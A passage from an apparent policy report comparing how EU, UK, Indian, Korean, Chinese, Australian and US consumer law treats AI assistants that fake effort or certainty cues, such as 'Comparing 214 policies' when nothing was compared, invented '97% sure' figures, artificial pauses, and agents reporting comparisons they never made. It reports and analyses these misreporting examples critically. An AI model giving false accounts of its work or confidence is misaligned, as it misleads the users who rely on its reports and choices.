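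The words "in a manner" suggest a workable compromise, because they describe how a company runs its interface rather than each item in it. A single "97% sure" would be weak evidence that a company runs its assistant deceptively. The evidence would be much stronger if the assistant attached that figure to thousands of recommendations and only 70% of them were right.

A broader definition could have avoided the problem. In a policy brief published before the proposal, the DSA Observatory (2026), an academic research project, recommended that consumer law cover all "influences, designs, and interactions" that people encounter online. A conversation with an assistant is clearly an interaction. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a Legal 500 article by the law firm William Fry, the proposal's recitals confirm that its rules on automated contracts cover AI systems. This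 does not settle whether an assistant's answers are part of its interface.

Whether a cue like "97% sure" counts as part of an interface may not matter much, because the ban on misleading actions covers false information either way. It matters more for an assistant that always sounds confident but rarely says anything an investigator could prove false. Only the ban on deceptive interfaces, or perhaps the general clause, would fit that case.

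### Keeping a free assistant

Sibony and colleagues point out that Article 3(3) would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. That would turn the view in the Commission's non-binding guidance into law.

This change would help most with free assistants. In the homework example, the company could no longer argue that asking another question is too remote from any purchase. An authority would only have to show that the false "Checking 50 sources" message was likely to make the average student keep using the assistant when they would otherwise have stopped. Buell and Norton found that a display of work raised people's predictions of their own future use, which offers some support but does not prove what they would do.

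Almost every feature of an app, including honest ones like speed, affects whether people keep using it. A broad definition of transactional decision would therefore make it more important to prove that the cue was false. Otherwise an authority could challenge an assistant simply because people enjoy it.

### Assistants that buy things

The DFA also has rules for assistants that make purchases. The legal scholar Christoph Busch had argued that the law needed to regulate such systems explicitly, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025). The Commission's impact assessment cites his work.

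Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as entering into a contract, without human intervention. Dolejš cites the law firm Bristows, which thinks the definition could include simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A system would still qualify if its user approved every purchase, but an assistant that can only recommend a product would not.

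Under Article 26, the company offering such a system would have to let users choose one of three levels of autonomy when they first use it:

1. The user confirms every contract the assistant proposes.
2. The user confirms only certain contracts, based on their own criteria, such as a maximum price.
3. The user confirms nothing, and the assistant makes contracts by itself.

The company would have to send the user a lasting record of this choice, and the user could change it at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the assistant would have to provide basic information such as the price and the seller's identity.

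Article 26(4)(b) is probably the most important rule for consumers. If the assistant's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the assistant must disclose it and get the user's confirmation. This applies even if the user has given the assistant full autonomy. Busch says the disclosure duty is meant to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

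Article 26 would not help the traveller in the insurance example, because it excludes financial services, which normally include insurance under EU consumer law. Suppose instead that the assistant books hotels. It displays "Comparing 214 hotels" without comparing any, then proposes one that paid for the recommendation. Article 26 would require the assistant to disclose the payment and wait for approval. The traveller might still approve, thinking that the hotel had also come out best in a thorough comparison.

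An authority could challenge the fake comparison under Article 10. Article 29 might also apply, because it bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A false comparison beside a disclosure could make the disclosure much less effective, but a company would reply that it had disclosed everything Article 26 requires.

False cues could also influence how much autonomy people give an assistant. A user who has spent a month watching an assistant appear to compare hundreds of offers may decide that it no longer needs supervision. The assistant could then make poor purchases for some time before the user noticed. Article 26 would protect this user against undisclosed payments, but not against an assistant that searches too little or is badly calibrated.

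Article 27 would relax some duties to provide information when software acts for both the buyer and the seller. That is reasonable for details that no person will read. But the change would not help a user find out afterwards whether the buyer's software compared other offers.

### Fines and evidence

The DFA would work with a regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, which the Commission proposed the same day. The Commission could investigate certain infringements that affect much of the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A major assistant often displays the same messages in every EU country, so a false message could plausibly qualify.

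In coordinated cross-border cases, national authorities would be able to fine a company, and the maximum fine would be at least 4% of its turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover and €500 million in those countries, the Commission's limit would be €600 million, while the national limit could be as low as €20 million. Both limits are well above the €10 million maximum that DeepSeek faces under its Italian commitments.

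Most of the evidence of false cues is in companies' records, so larger fines will not make the cues easier to detect. Before the proposal came out, *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, called for businesses to have to prove that they comply with the law once consumers signal possible misconduct. A user who suspected a fake comparison could then raise the issue without access to the logs, and the company would have to produce them. This would be more useful against false effort cues than a higher fine. The rule would need some threshold, because companies could otherwise face demands for records whenever someone disliked an answer.

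### Objections

Civil-society groups have had mixed reactions to the proposal. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), welcomes the new bans but argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. This is a fair criticism of Article 26, which leaves people to decide how far to trust an assistant whose work they can't observe. It is much weaker against Article 10, because that ban applies whether or not the user notices anything.

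The same article cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. The estimate covers everything from subscriptions to computer games, so it is little help in judging the benefits of banning false cues.

Businesses can object that much of the law is unnecessary. *A New Layer in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, a February 2026 PYMNTS article, argued that existing EU laws already partly cover many of the practices. That is true of the fake insurance comparison but less so of an artificial pause, which contains no false statement and usually falls outside the DSA's ban as well.

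Companies can also complain that "likely to manipulate" is vague. Jakubek criticizes existing EU law for leaving businesses unsure where lawful influence ends, and the same criticism would apply to Article 10. It would give little help to a designer choosing between a one-second and a three-second animation. Longer blacklists and official guidance could reduce the uncertainty, but they can't list every design in advance.

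The timetable is another possible objection. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for redesigning interfaces across the whole consumer internet. A year should be more than enough to remove a fake progress message, but correcting a model's confidence could take longer, especially for a small company that uses another company's model and cannot retrain it.

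As of December 2026, the DFA is at the start of the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must agree on a text. Neither had taken a position the day after the proposal's publication. The DSA took about 22 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the DFA would apply from around autumn 2029. Until then, authorities would have to challenge false cues mainly under the UCPD.

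## How do other countries' laws treat them?

The United Kingdom, India, South Korea, China and Australia have all written new consumer or AI rules since 2023, but none has a rule aimed at faked displays of work, thought or confidence. A fake comparison of insurance policies would probably still be illegal in all five, usually under a general ban on misleading customers. The new rules make more difference to how easily a regulator can punish a company and to how the law treats cues that make no clear claim.

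### The United Kingdom

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced Britain's version of the UCPD on 6 April 2025 and kept most of its structure. Section 226, the provision closest to covering faked cues, applies to false information and any "overall presentation" likely to deceive the average consumer. As in the EU, the practice must also be likely to change a transactional decision.

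The British Act is slightly broader than the UCPD. It covers the matters that the UCPD lists and "any other matter relevant to a transactional decision", so a lawyer would not have to show which listed matter "Weighing your needs" falls under. Under the Act, the average consumer is also assumed not to know what the trader has concealed, even if they could have learned it elsewhere. If a company hid the fact that its assistant compared nothing, it would therefore struggle to argue that everyone knows progress messages are for show.

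None of the 32 entries on the Act's blacklist covers faked work or invented confidence, but the entry on fake reviews is similar. It bans a review that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". Ministers can add entries by regulation if they consult first and Parliament approves, which is usually much quicker than passing a new Act.

Misleading consumers can also be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. A company facing prosecution can plead a mistake or accident if it took all reasonable precautions. This defence would probably protect a careful company in variant 3 of the insurance example, where the model wrote "97% sure" unprompted. But it applies only to criminal charges, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act without bringing any.

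The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used to need a court to enforce consumer law. It can now fine companies and order refunds itself, according to White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences*, a law-firm briefing. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. The first company to pay was the Automobile Association, which had not shown customers the full price upfront. It paid £4.2 million and had to refund more than £760,000, according to Reed Smith's *UK CMA investigation into drip pricing*.

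Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counts 20 investigations under the new powers and more than £11.8 million in fines since April 2026. Many of the investigations concern prices or reviews, and none appears to concern what an assistant writes in a conversation. Still, a company that faked a comparison in Britain could face a large fine for a first offence, which is less likely in the United States.

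The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. This is the clearest official answer so far to the question in variant 3 of whether the company made the claim. A court could still disagree, because guidance does not change the Act.

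One of the CMA's examples closely resembles the insurance assistant. In it, an AI agent asks customers for their preferences, then recommends the cheapest matching deals. The business should prominently disclose how much of the market the agent looked at, what data it searched and any limits on the results. A service that displayed "Comparing 214 policies" after fetching one paid answer would be hiding that information. The CMA also warns businesses not to overstate what their AI can do, which could apply to an invented confidence figure.

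Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The same day, the CMA (2026) wrote that the way a company presents an agent should be "consistent with how it operates in practice". A false progress message fails that standard almost by definition. Meta has changed its terms and conditions after discussions with the CMA, which is still reviewing how Meta presents Muse and how the agent works.

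Artificial pauses remain harder to challenge because a silent pause contains no misleading claim. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA cites its false-urgency cases as evidence that the law covers how companies design systems to influence people, as well as what they say. But those cases involved misleading claims.

### India and South Korea

India and South Korea have banned specific dark patterns. According to the law firm JSA (2023), India's Central Consumer Protection Authority issued guidelines in November 2023 with an annexure that lists 13 patterns, including false urgency, drip pricing and disguised advertisements. The entry closest to a faked cue is "rogue malware", which covers tricking people into believing that their computer has a virus. That trick is similar to the fake scan in the Office Depot case, but the entry would not cover a fake insurance comparison.

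The guidelines also contain a general definition of a dark pattern, which Vikaspedia's *The Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns, 2023* reproduces. It covers interface practices "designed to mislead or trick users" into doing something they did not originally intend, by impairing their choice. This fits a scripted comparison much better than any of the 13 entries, but it has two weaknesses:

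- The practice must also amount to a misleading advertisement, an unfair trade practice or a violation of consumer rights. An official would therefore have to prove an ordinary breach of consumer law anyway.
- "Designed to" suggests that somebody planned the deception, which would probably exclude the unprompted "97% sure".

The list may be easier to extend than a statute. According to the legal news site Verdictum, the notification can also cover dark patterns that are not in the annexure.

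India has started to enforce the guidelines. In August 2026 the authority fined nine platforms a total of about 2 million rupees (roughly $20,000), according to *CCPA Fines IndiGo, Zepto, FirstCry for Dark Patterns* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. Fines this small would hardly deter a major AI company. The delivery app Zepto paid the most, 700,000 rupees, for drip pricing and for adding items to customers' baskets without asking. The education company Physics Wallah had pre-selected a donation, and the airline IndiGo reworded a message that shamed customers for declining an offer. An official could find most of these tricks just by using the app, but a fake comparison would be harder to detect.

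India's amended e-commerce rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to India Briefing's *India’s E-Commerce Rules 2026* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Govt tightens e-commerce rules to curb deceptive pricing, search practices* (2026) reports that the rules bar online platforms from manipulating search results in ways that mislead users or make the results less relevant. If an assistant's answer counts as a search result, the ban could cover the paid recommendation of policy A. It would be less useful against a fake comparison displayed above an honest recommendation, because the comparison doesn't change the result.

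South Korea's list is shorter and closed. Since 14 February 2025, its E-Commerce Act has banned six types of dark pattern: hidden renewals, drip pricing, pre-selected options, misleading visual hierarchy, obstacles to cancelling, and repeated interference. The Korea Fair Trade Commission had identified 13 harmful types in 2023 but proposed legislation for only six. According to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating 'Online Fishing'*, the commission worried that broad rules could stifle legitimate marketing.

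*Stricter regulation of online dark patterns*, an article by the law firm Shin & Kim, presents the six bans as filling gaps in earlier law, so fake comparisons are not legal just because the bans do not mention them. Article 21 of the same Act already banned attracting customers with false or exaggerated facts or by deceptive methods, and this older rule comes closest to covering a faked cue. The closest of the six new bans is the one on visual hierarchy, which applies when a design makes one option look like the only one. It also concerns a false belief, but about what the customer can choose rather than what the system did.

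A closed list can be very precise. The ban on repeated interference stops a business from repeatedly asking customers to change a choice they have made, unless it lets them switch off such requests for at least seven days, according to Chambers' *Amendment to E-Commerce Act Strengthening Regulations on Dark Patterns Took Effect*. A designer can follow that rule without a lawyer, which matters because the commission has said it will also act on violations committed in ignorance, as Asia Business Daily reports, and the penalties include suspending a company's business.

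### China

Of the five, only China has new rules specifically about conversational AI. Five Chinese agencies published the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

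China's rules cover systems that simulate human personality traits, "thinking patterns" and communication styles in continuous emotional interaction with users, according to a Xinhua report in Macau Post Daily, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). "Thinking patterns" seems to describe deliberation cues, since a "Thinking" display can imitate a person weighing options. But the requirement of continuous emotional interaction excludes most shopping assistants. The compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions also reports that the final version excludes customer-service bots and productivity tools.

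IAPP's *China's new AI rules* says the measures respond to concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among minors and older people. A December 2025 draft would have banned using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. That wording is broad enough to include a fake comparison, but it would have applied only to the services the measures cover. A more likely target is a companion app that pretends to spend a minute thinking about a user's bad day. The pause could deepen the user's attachment, and the regulator would not need to show that the user bought anything. The insurance assistant would fall under China's general consumer law, which bans false or misleading publicity.

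China's rules also require providers to carry out a safety assessment and report to the provincial authorities before they release a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. A similar assessment for ordinary assistants could compare progress messages with the system's logs before anyone complained, but it would be a heavy burden for a small company whose only cue is a spinning icon.

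### Australia

Australia's general ban on unfair trading practices is now law. Parliament passed it without amendment on 2 July 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026). According to the lawyers' magazine LSJ, the ban covers conduct that manipulates consumers or unreasonably distorts the environment in which they make a decision, if it is likely to cause them detriment. The detriment can be "financial or otherwise", according to Bright Law's *Unfair trading practices ban passed by Parliament*.

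An Australian regulator could challenge "Comparing 214 policies" without the new ban, because section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law already prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. Section 18 is the Australian provision that most closely fits a faked cue, and it is probably the simplest of the five countries' rules to apply. The regulator does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that a customer suffered a loss, so section 18 applies even in variant 2, where the recommended policy was the best one.

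Parliament wrote the new ban for conduct that may not clearly count as misleading, so it is more relevant to artificial pauses. A company that adds nine seconds to each answer to make it seem more thoughtful is arguably manipulating its users, but the regulator would also have to show likely detriment. Across a billion answers, the delay would waste 2.5 million hours, but it is doubtful that a court would count nine seconds as a detriment to any one person. The EU's proposed ban on deceptive interfaces would not require the regulator to show likely detriment.

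Australia's best-known consumer case involving an AI assistant is about prices. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft after the company added its assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365 subscriptions. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft told some 2.7 million customers that they had to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper third option. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation in July 2026 and has made no finding, according to its *Microsoft* (2026). These cases could help a customer who was not told about a cheaper plan, but neither concerns what Copilot tells users in conversation.

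### The same cues under five laws

The table applies each country's rules to three cues from an ordinary shopping assistant.

| Country | Scripted "Comparing 214 policies" with no comparison | Silent pause added to impress users | Unprompted "97% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Very probably unlawful | Possible if it is likely to change a decision | The company is probably responsible, but the figure must be misleading |
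| India | Probably unlawful under general consumer law | Unlikely | Doubtful under the guidelines, because nobody designed it to mislead |
| South Korea | Outside the six bans, but probably unlawful under the older one | Outside the six bans | Outside the six bans; uncertain under the older one |
| China | Outside the AI measures, but probably unlawful under general consumer law | Outside the AI measures | Outside the AI measures; uncertain under general consumer law |
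| Australia | Very probably unlawful | Possible from July 2027 if it is likely to cause detriment | Possible if the figure is misleading |

Closed lists give companies certainty, but they are based on tricks that officials had already seen, mostly on shopping sites. Many academic catalogues have the same limitation. Legal lists also take time to write. South Korea took 22 months to go from its April 2023 policy plan to bans in force, and adding an entry for fake comparisons could take as long.

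General bans can cover a cue that nobody has listed, but a regulator has to find a case, gather evidence and persuade a court or its own decision-makers. Until then, designers have only broad words such as "misleading" or "manipulates" to guide them. This is mainly a problem for pauses and confident wording.

Rules written for AI have mostly addressed other harms. China's rules address emotional dependence, and the American state laws address both dependence and AI posing as human.

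Britain's combination of a general ban, specific guidance and direct fines seems best suited to false effort cues. The CMA's comparison-service example shows companies what to disclose, and the CMA can use the Act to punish those that mislead customers. India and South Korea could copy part of this approach without changing their lists, by publishing guidance on how their general bans apply to AI assistants.

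## What does conversational AI make harder for these laws?

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with advertisements, shops and websites in mind. An advertisement has fixed wording and a known author, and an investigator can look at the same copy the customer saw. A reply from an AI assistant may exist only once, in words that nobody at the company chose. This creates seven difficulties, some of which are gaps in the law and others problems with finding evidence.

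### Is a sentence a design?

A general ban on deception applies to a false claim whether it appears on a button or in a reply. Rules about interfaces, such as Article 25 of the DSA and Article 10 of the proposed DFA, are harder to apply to replies because a company can argue that a generated sentence is content rather than design.

An AI assistant can now do in words much of what used to require screen design. Shi and colleagues compare padded answers to obstruction, the dark pattern that makes people click through extra steps, because needless explanations and follow-up questions also prolong the user's effort. Kran and colleagues looked for conversational versions of older patterns and found one for trick wording but none for fake urgency or hidden subscriptions. They left out fake scarcity, reasoning that it concerns products rather than conversation. That reason is weaker now, since an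 assistant that books flights can easily write "only two seats left".

Leiser and Santos argue that regulators concentrate too much on what appears on the screen. In the decisions they studied, authorities neglected deception in a product's system architecture, the underlying structure that governs how it stores, processes and passes on data. One of their few examples is Google, which kept storing users' locations after they had turned location tracking off. Google paid nearly $392 million to settle a case about location tracking. Users could not tell from the screen that the setting was false, just as they cannot tell that a "Comparing 214 policies" message is false when no comparison is running.

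Voice assistants make a purely visual definition of an interface look even less adequate. Leiser and Santos think the DSA's wording seems aimed at ordinary graphical interfaces, although a creative court could treat the processes behind an interface as part of its "functionalities". A simpler argument for including language is that speech is almost the whole interface on a smart speaker, so a court that excluded it would exempt most of the product from the rule.

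Treating every sentence an assistant writes as part of its interface would go too far, because any factual mistake could then count as a deceptive design. A court could instead include only statements about the assistant's own work or reliability. That would cover "I checked the museum's website", which describes how the product works, but not "The museum is open on Mondays", which is content.

### What if nobody chose the cue?

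Training can teach a model to sound certain without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Language models can also produce dark patterns when they are used to design web pages. In *Deception at Scale* (2025), four models wrote 1,080 components for online shops, and 603 of them (55.8%) contained at least one deceptive design. The study tested shop components rather than cues in assistants, but a business that published such components could end up with dark patterns that no employee had thought of.

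How much this matters depends on the law's wording:

- Some laws ignore intent. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, list no such element in the US deception test, and the UCPD's ban on misleading actions has none either.
- Some proposals accept either intent or effect. The DETOUR Act, a 2019 US Senate bill quoted in The Decision Lab's *Beyond 'The Social Dilemma'*, would have covered interfaces with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices, though only to obtain their consent or data.
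- Some rules appear to require a plan, such as India's guidelines on practices "designed to mislead or trick users".

The EU's AI Act speaks of "purposefully manipulative" techniques but accepts either an aim or an effect of distorting behaviour.

Laws that ignore intent handle this difficulty best. Although companies can reasonably object to liability for a single odd reply they could not foresee, they chose to release a system that writes such replies, and customers cannot correct it. A regulator can consider a company's innocence when setting the penalty, for example by ordering a correction first and saving large fines for companies that knew about the problem. Even a law that requires intent may eventually apply if a company finds a false cue in its own tests and chooses to keep it.

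Intent is an awkward test for conversational AI, even within Leiser and Santos's own categories. They describe the "darkest" patterns as techniques that someone has purposely built into a system, yet they include machine-learning systems that change in ways even their developers can't predict. An assistant's unprompted claim to be "97% sure" is this kind of unpredictable behavior, and nobody purposely built it in.

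### What would make "thinking" untrue?

Some cues are too vague to be true or false until someone decides what they mean. The table defines five of them narrowly.

| Cue | What would make it untrue | How an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Comparing 214 policies" | The system compared fewer, or none | Read the logs |
| "Thinking" | The model generated no reasoning before it answered | Read the logs |
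| "Weighing your needs" | Nothing the user said about their needs could have changed the answer | Repeat the request with different needs |
| "97% sure" | Answers with this figure are right much less often | Score many answers |
| "I'm fairly sure" | Answers with this phrase are right less often than users take it to mean | Survey users, then score many answers |

"Thinking" could also mean that the displayed reasoning produced the answer, or that the model is conscious. Research on displayed reasoning shows how hard it is to test whether that reasoning produced the answer, and no consumer authority could settle whether a model is conscious. A regulator would do better to hold the label alone to its narrow meaning and expect more only where the company displays further detail. For example, a passage about two policies' medical cover implies that the system looked at that cover.

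Claims are easiest to disprove when investigators can check them against logs, because a single log can show that a message was false. Disproving a message such as "Weighing your needs" may require an experiment. An investigator could ask for travel insurance as a 25-year-old going to the beach, a 70-year-old with a heart condition, and a hundred other travellers. If the assistant recommended policy A to all of them, the company would struggle to argue that their needs had affected the answer.

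Showing that an assistant overstates its confidence takes statistics, but not much data. Suppose an investigator scores 100 recommendations marked "97% sure" and finds 10 wrong. A well-calibrated assistant would get 3 wrong on average, and would get 10 or more wrong in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, assuming that one error does not make another more likely. Testing a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" also requires a survey of how users interpret it. If most users take it to mean at least a 70% chance and the answers are right half the time, the phrase is misleading.

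### Private conversations that may never repeat

An investigator can open a shopping website and see roughly what customers see, but conversations with assistants are private, and the same question can bring a different answer each time. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues note, a language model can also generate manipulation in real time and personalise it to the user. One user's screenshot is therefore weak evidence of what others saw, and an investigator's failure to reproduce the response does not show that it was a one-off. Comparing users is also hard because, as Leiser and Santos point out, a difference between two people's experiences may come from personalisation, an A/B test, timing or chance.

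*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper from the European Policy Centre think tank, argues that EU law has many of the right principles but that enforcing them will be nearly impossible without a system for monitoring manipulative features. The paper is about emotional companions, but its warning that safeguards can weaken during a conversation is also useful for anyone testing assistants. In one test, ChatGPT gave researchers posing as 13-year-olds dangerous advice on self-harm within two minutes, and a more detailed and dangerous answer after 65 minutes. A tester who asked only one question would miss such changes.

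Regulators can test an assistant by having software play the customer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite simulations with more than 157,000 turns of conversation. If an assistant gives a percentage unprompted in one of every 500 insurance conversations, collecting 100 examples would take about 50,000 conversations, which is a lot of testing but feasible with software.

Goutbeek proposes independent assessments modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. Such assessments would suit certainty cues, because testers can score answers without the company's help. Testers would have to keep changing the questions, or companies could train their models to do well on the test.

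Sampling is much less useful for detecting a fake comparison, so the regulator usually has to demand records. Conversation records may reveal users' illnesses or debts, but an investigator often doesn't need the text of the conversations. A list of which programs ran, and when, may be enough to show that no comparison took place.

### Three companies behind one answer

In the insurance example, one company may have trained the model, another may have built the app, and the insurer behind policy A paid for the recommendation. Each could blame the others. The app maker probably wrote "Comparing 214 policies" and can check whether the comparison ran. The model maker's training probably influenced the unprompted "97% sure", although the app maker's standing instructions could have encouraged it. The insurer may never have seen the display.

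Regulators should hold the app maker responsible first, because it deals with the customer and controls what appears on the screen. Britain's CMA already takes this view in its guidance, and the EU's *CHS Tour Services* ruling supports it. An app maker that passes on a model maker's misleading reasoning summary is in much the same position as the travel agency in that case, which relied on what its hotels had told it.

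This can be harsh on a small app maker, which may not be able to retrain the model or read the full reasoning behind a summary. But the app maker can remove cues it cannot verify, and it can use its contract with the model maker to require test results or compensation. A regulator may also be able to pursue a model maker that knowingly sold a false display, as the FTC pursued Office Depot's software supplier. Selling a general-purpose model that is sometimes overconfident is much less like that case.

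A case against the insurer would probably depend on showing that it requested the fake comparison or knew about it. In the US, 21 states also exempt insurance companies from their general consumer-protection statutes, according to Gillis and colleagues. That exemption may not cover an app maker that isn't an insurer, which is another reason to start with the app maker.

Advertising could make such disputes more common. In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to put advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier and, as Goutbeek reports, committed to labelling them clearly and keeping them separate from answers. While that separation holds, advertisers have little to do with the assistant's cues. If payments began to influence the answers, an investigator would need the advertising contracts as well as the logs.

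### Deception that helps the user

A strict ban on false cues could remove some that people are glad to have. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes an example of benevolent deception in the telephone networks of the 1960s. When the switching equipment misdialled, engineers let the call go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed the mistake was theirs, hung up and tried again.

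Adar has since collected hundreds of examples. Researchers have experimented with rehabilitation robots that under-report how much force a patient is using, so that the patient pushes harder. When Netflix's servers failed, the service switched from personal recommendations to a list of popular films. A false belief about AI may itself be helpful. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people performed better and responded faster when they thought an AI system was helping them, although the system was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to do badly. The study does not show that such beliefs help anyone choose between products.

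Adar and colleagues analyse deception in terms of motive, means and opportunity, a model from criminology that Tan and colleagues apply to artificial delays. The motive for a delay may be to encourage reflection, the means is control over the timing, and the opportunity exists because users cannot easily check how long the processing took. A manipulative pause can have the same means and opportunity and differ only in motive, and a company can have both motives at once. Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing tools might deliberately slow the tools' responses, but they warn that novices may trust slow answers too much.

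Pacific Standard distinguishes deception that benefits the user from deception that benefits the system's owner at the user's expense. This distinction is hard to apply to a subscription, because anything that pleases users also tends to earn money. A better test, which Adar suggested in an interview for VICE's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, is whether the user has chosen the goal that the deception serves. Someone who wants to become more punctual might accept a map app that overstates journey times. This would be more questionable if the company had decided for them that they should be punctual. Adar also said that transparency is generally the best option.

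The robot's false reading helps the rehabilitation patient get stronger, as the patient wants, but a fake comparison does nothing to help the insurance customer find a good policy. Netflix's fallback is harder to judge. It closely resembles an assistant that switches to a weaker model without telling the user. Such deception becomes steering when the false belief changes someone's choice. A free user may lose little from the switch, but a subscriber who paid for the stronger model may renew without knowing what they received.

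Consumer law has no general exception for well-meant deception. In the United States, benefits to consumers count under the unfairness test but not under the deception test. Many harmless falsehoods would be lawful anyway because they are not material. A company can often provide the same benefit honestly. If a pause helps people think, the screen could read "Take a moment to check your plans" and let them skip the pause.

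### Agents that spend the money first

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act for the user. An agent might book a hotel and then report, "Compared 214 hotels and chose the best," when it had compared none. The user may read this false report a week later or never. A deception case usually depends on whether a false claim is likely to affect a decision, but here the agent spent the money before making the claim.

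A lawyer could point to later decisions, such as whether to cancel the booking, keep paying for the agent or let it spend more without asking. These can count under both Section 5 and the UCPD. The lawyer could also rely on earlier promises. If the user turned off confirmations because the company had promised to compare hundreds of hotels, the false claim came before the spending.

Neither argument works well when one piece of software misleads another. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which AI agents followed dark patterns in controlled web environments. A false "only one room left" might therefore rush an agent into booking, or a seller's agent might falsely tell a buyer's agent that it had checked every room. The test in consumer law is whether a claim would mislead a reasonable or average consumer, but no consumer saw these claims. A court could treat a claim made to the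 agent as a claim made to its user, but that would stretch rules written for people. The DFA has new rules on agents, though Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well here.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a US financial law, fits better. Gillis and colleagues explain that it bans "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in their interests. An agent that only pretends to shop around could violate this ban even if nobody reads its report. But the ban covers only consumer financial products and services, so it would not apply to an ordinary hotel booking.

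### Holes in the law and problems of proof

The most important gap is the difficulty of proof. Faking a comparison is probably already unlawful in every country discussed here. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly places dark patterns in the United States squarely within long-standing law on fraud and consumer protection. But the evidence of a faked comparison is usually in the company's own records. Leiser and Santos found no enforcement decisions on the "darkest" patterns, but they think this may be due to a lack of evidence or enforcement capacity.

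False certainty ranks second. Outsiders can collect much of the evidence, but the law is less settled. The main US and EU rulings do not establish whether a statement the assistant makes unprompted counts as the company's claim, or how a model maker and an app maker should share responsibility for it. A court could answer both questions under the existing bans.

Conversational AI exposes three narrow gaps in these laws. The most serious is claims that pass only between pieces of software, which will matter more if people let agents make more of their purchases. Pauses and a confident tone come next, because they may contain no statement that a regulator can disprove. The least serious is the doubt about whether interface laws cover generated sentences, since general bans on deception already cover false ones.

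The Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026) also refer to "existing regulatory gaps, including with regard to enforcement".

Countries differ in who gathers the evidence. Chronopoulos, in *Enforcing Unfair Competition Law Against AI-Driven Dark Patterns*, contrasts Germany, which relies mainly on private cases led by trade and consumer associations, with Britain, where the CMA has wide investigative powers and a specialist data unit. The FTC relies mostly on litigation. A German consumer association could test an assistant's stated confidence from outside as well as any regulator could, but it would find a fake comparison much harder to expose because it lacks the CMA's powers to investigate inside the company.

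## Would disclosure to users be enough?

Disclosure can clarify a cue that is true but easy to misread, but it can't fix a false one. If a company displays "Comparing 214 policies" and then admits it compared none, it has only contradicted itself. Experiments also suggest that general warnings have little effect, though specific warnings shown at the right moment sometimes change what people do.

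### Five notices a law could require

The table gives a sample of each notice for the travel-insurance assistant. The figures in the calibration record are invented.

| Form | Sample text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice under the chat box | "This assistant can make mistakes. Check the policy before you buy." | It is the same for good and bad answers |
| Label on a decorative animation | "This animation only means that your answer is on its way." | It gives people more to read but is unlikely to affect a decision |
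| Statement beside a reasoning display | "This is a summary of the model's reasoning. It may leave out what decided the answer." | Users still don't know what is missing |
| Published calibration record | "Last year, 720 of 1,000 recommendations marked '95% sure' or higher were right." | Someone has to decide what counts as a right recommendation |
| Notice at the moment of purchase | "Before you pay: we checked one policy, and its insurer paid us to recommend it." | It contradicts what the user has just seen |

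The standing notice would cost companies the least, and Italy's competition authority has already obtained versions of it from DeepSeek and Mistral. The calibration record and the purchase notice require much more work, because the company has to score its assistant's answers or check its logs. In the United States, a requirement to make any of the five disclosures would also have to respect constitutional limits on compelled speech.

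### Telling people what they are talking to

Some US states and the EU already require companies to tell people, in certain situations, when they are dealing with a bot. An early experiment suggested that this could have a huge effect. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to a financial services company's customers in *Machines versus Humans*. Either a chatbot or a human made each call, and the researchers varied whether and when customers learned that the caller was a bot, according to the publisher's press release (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*).

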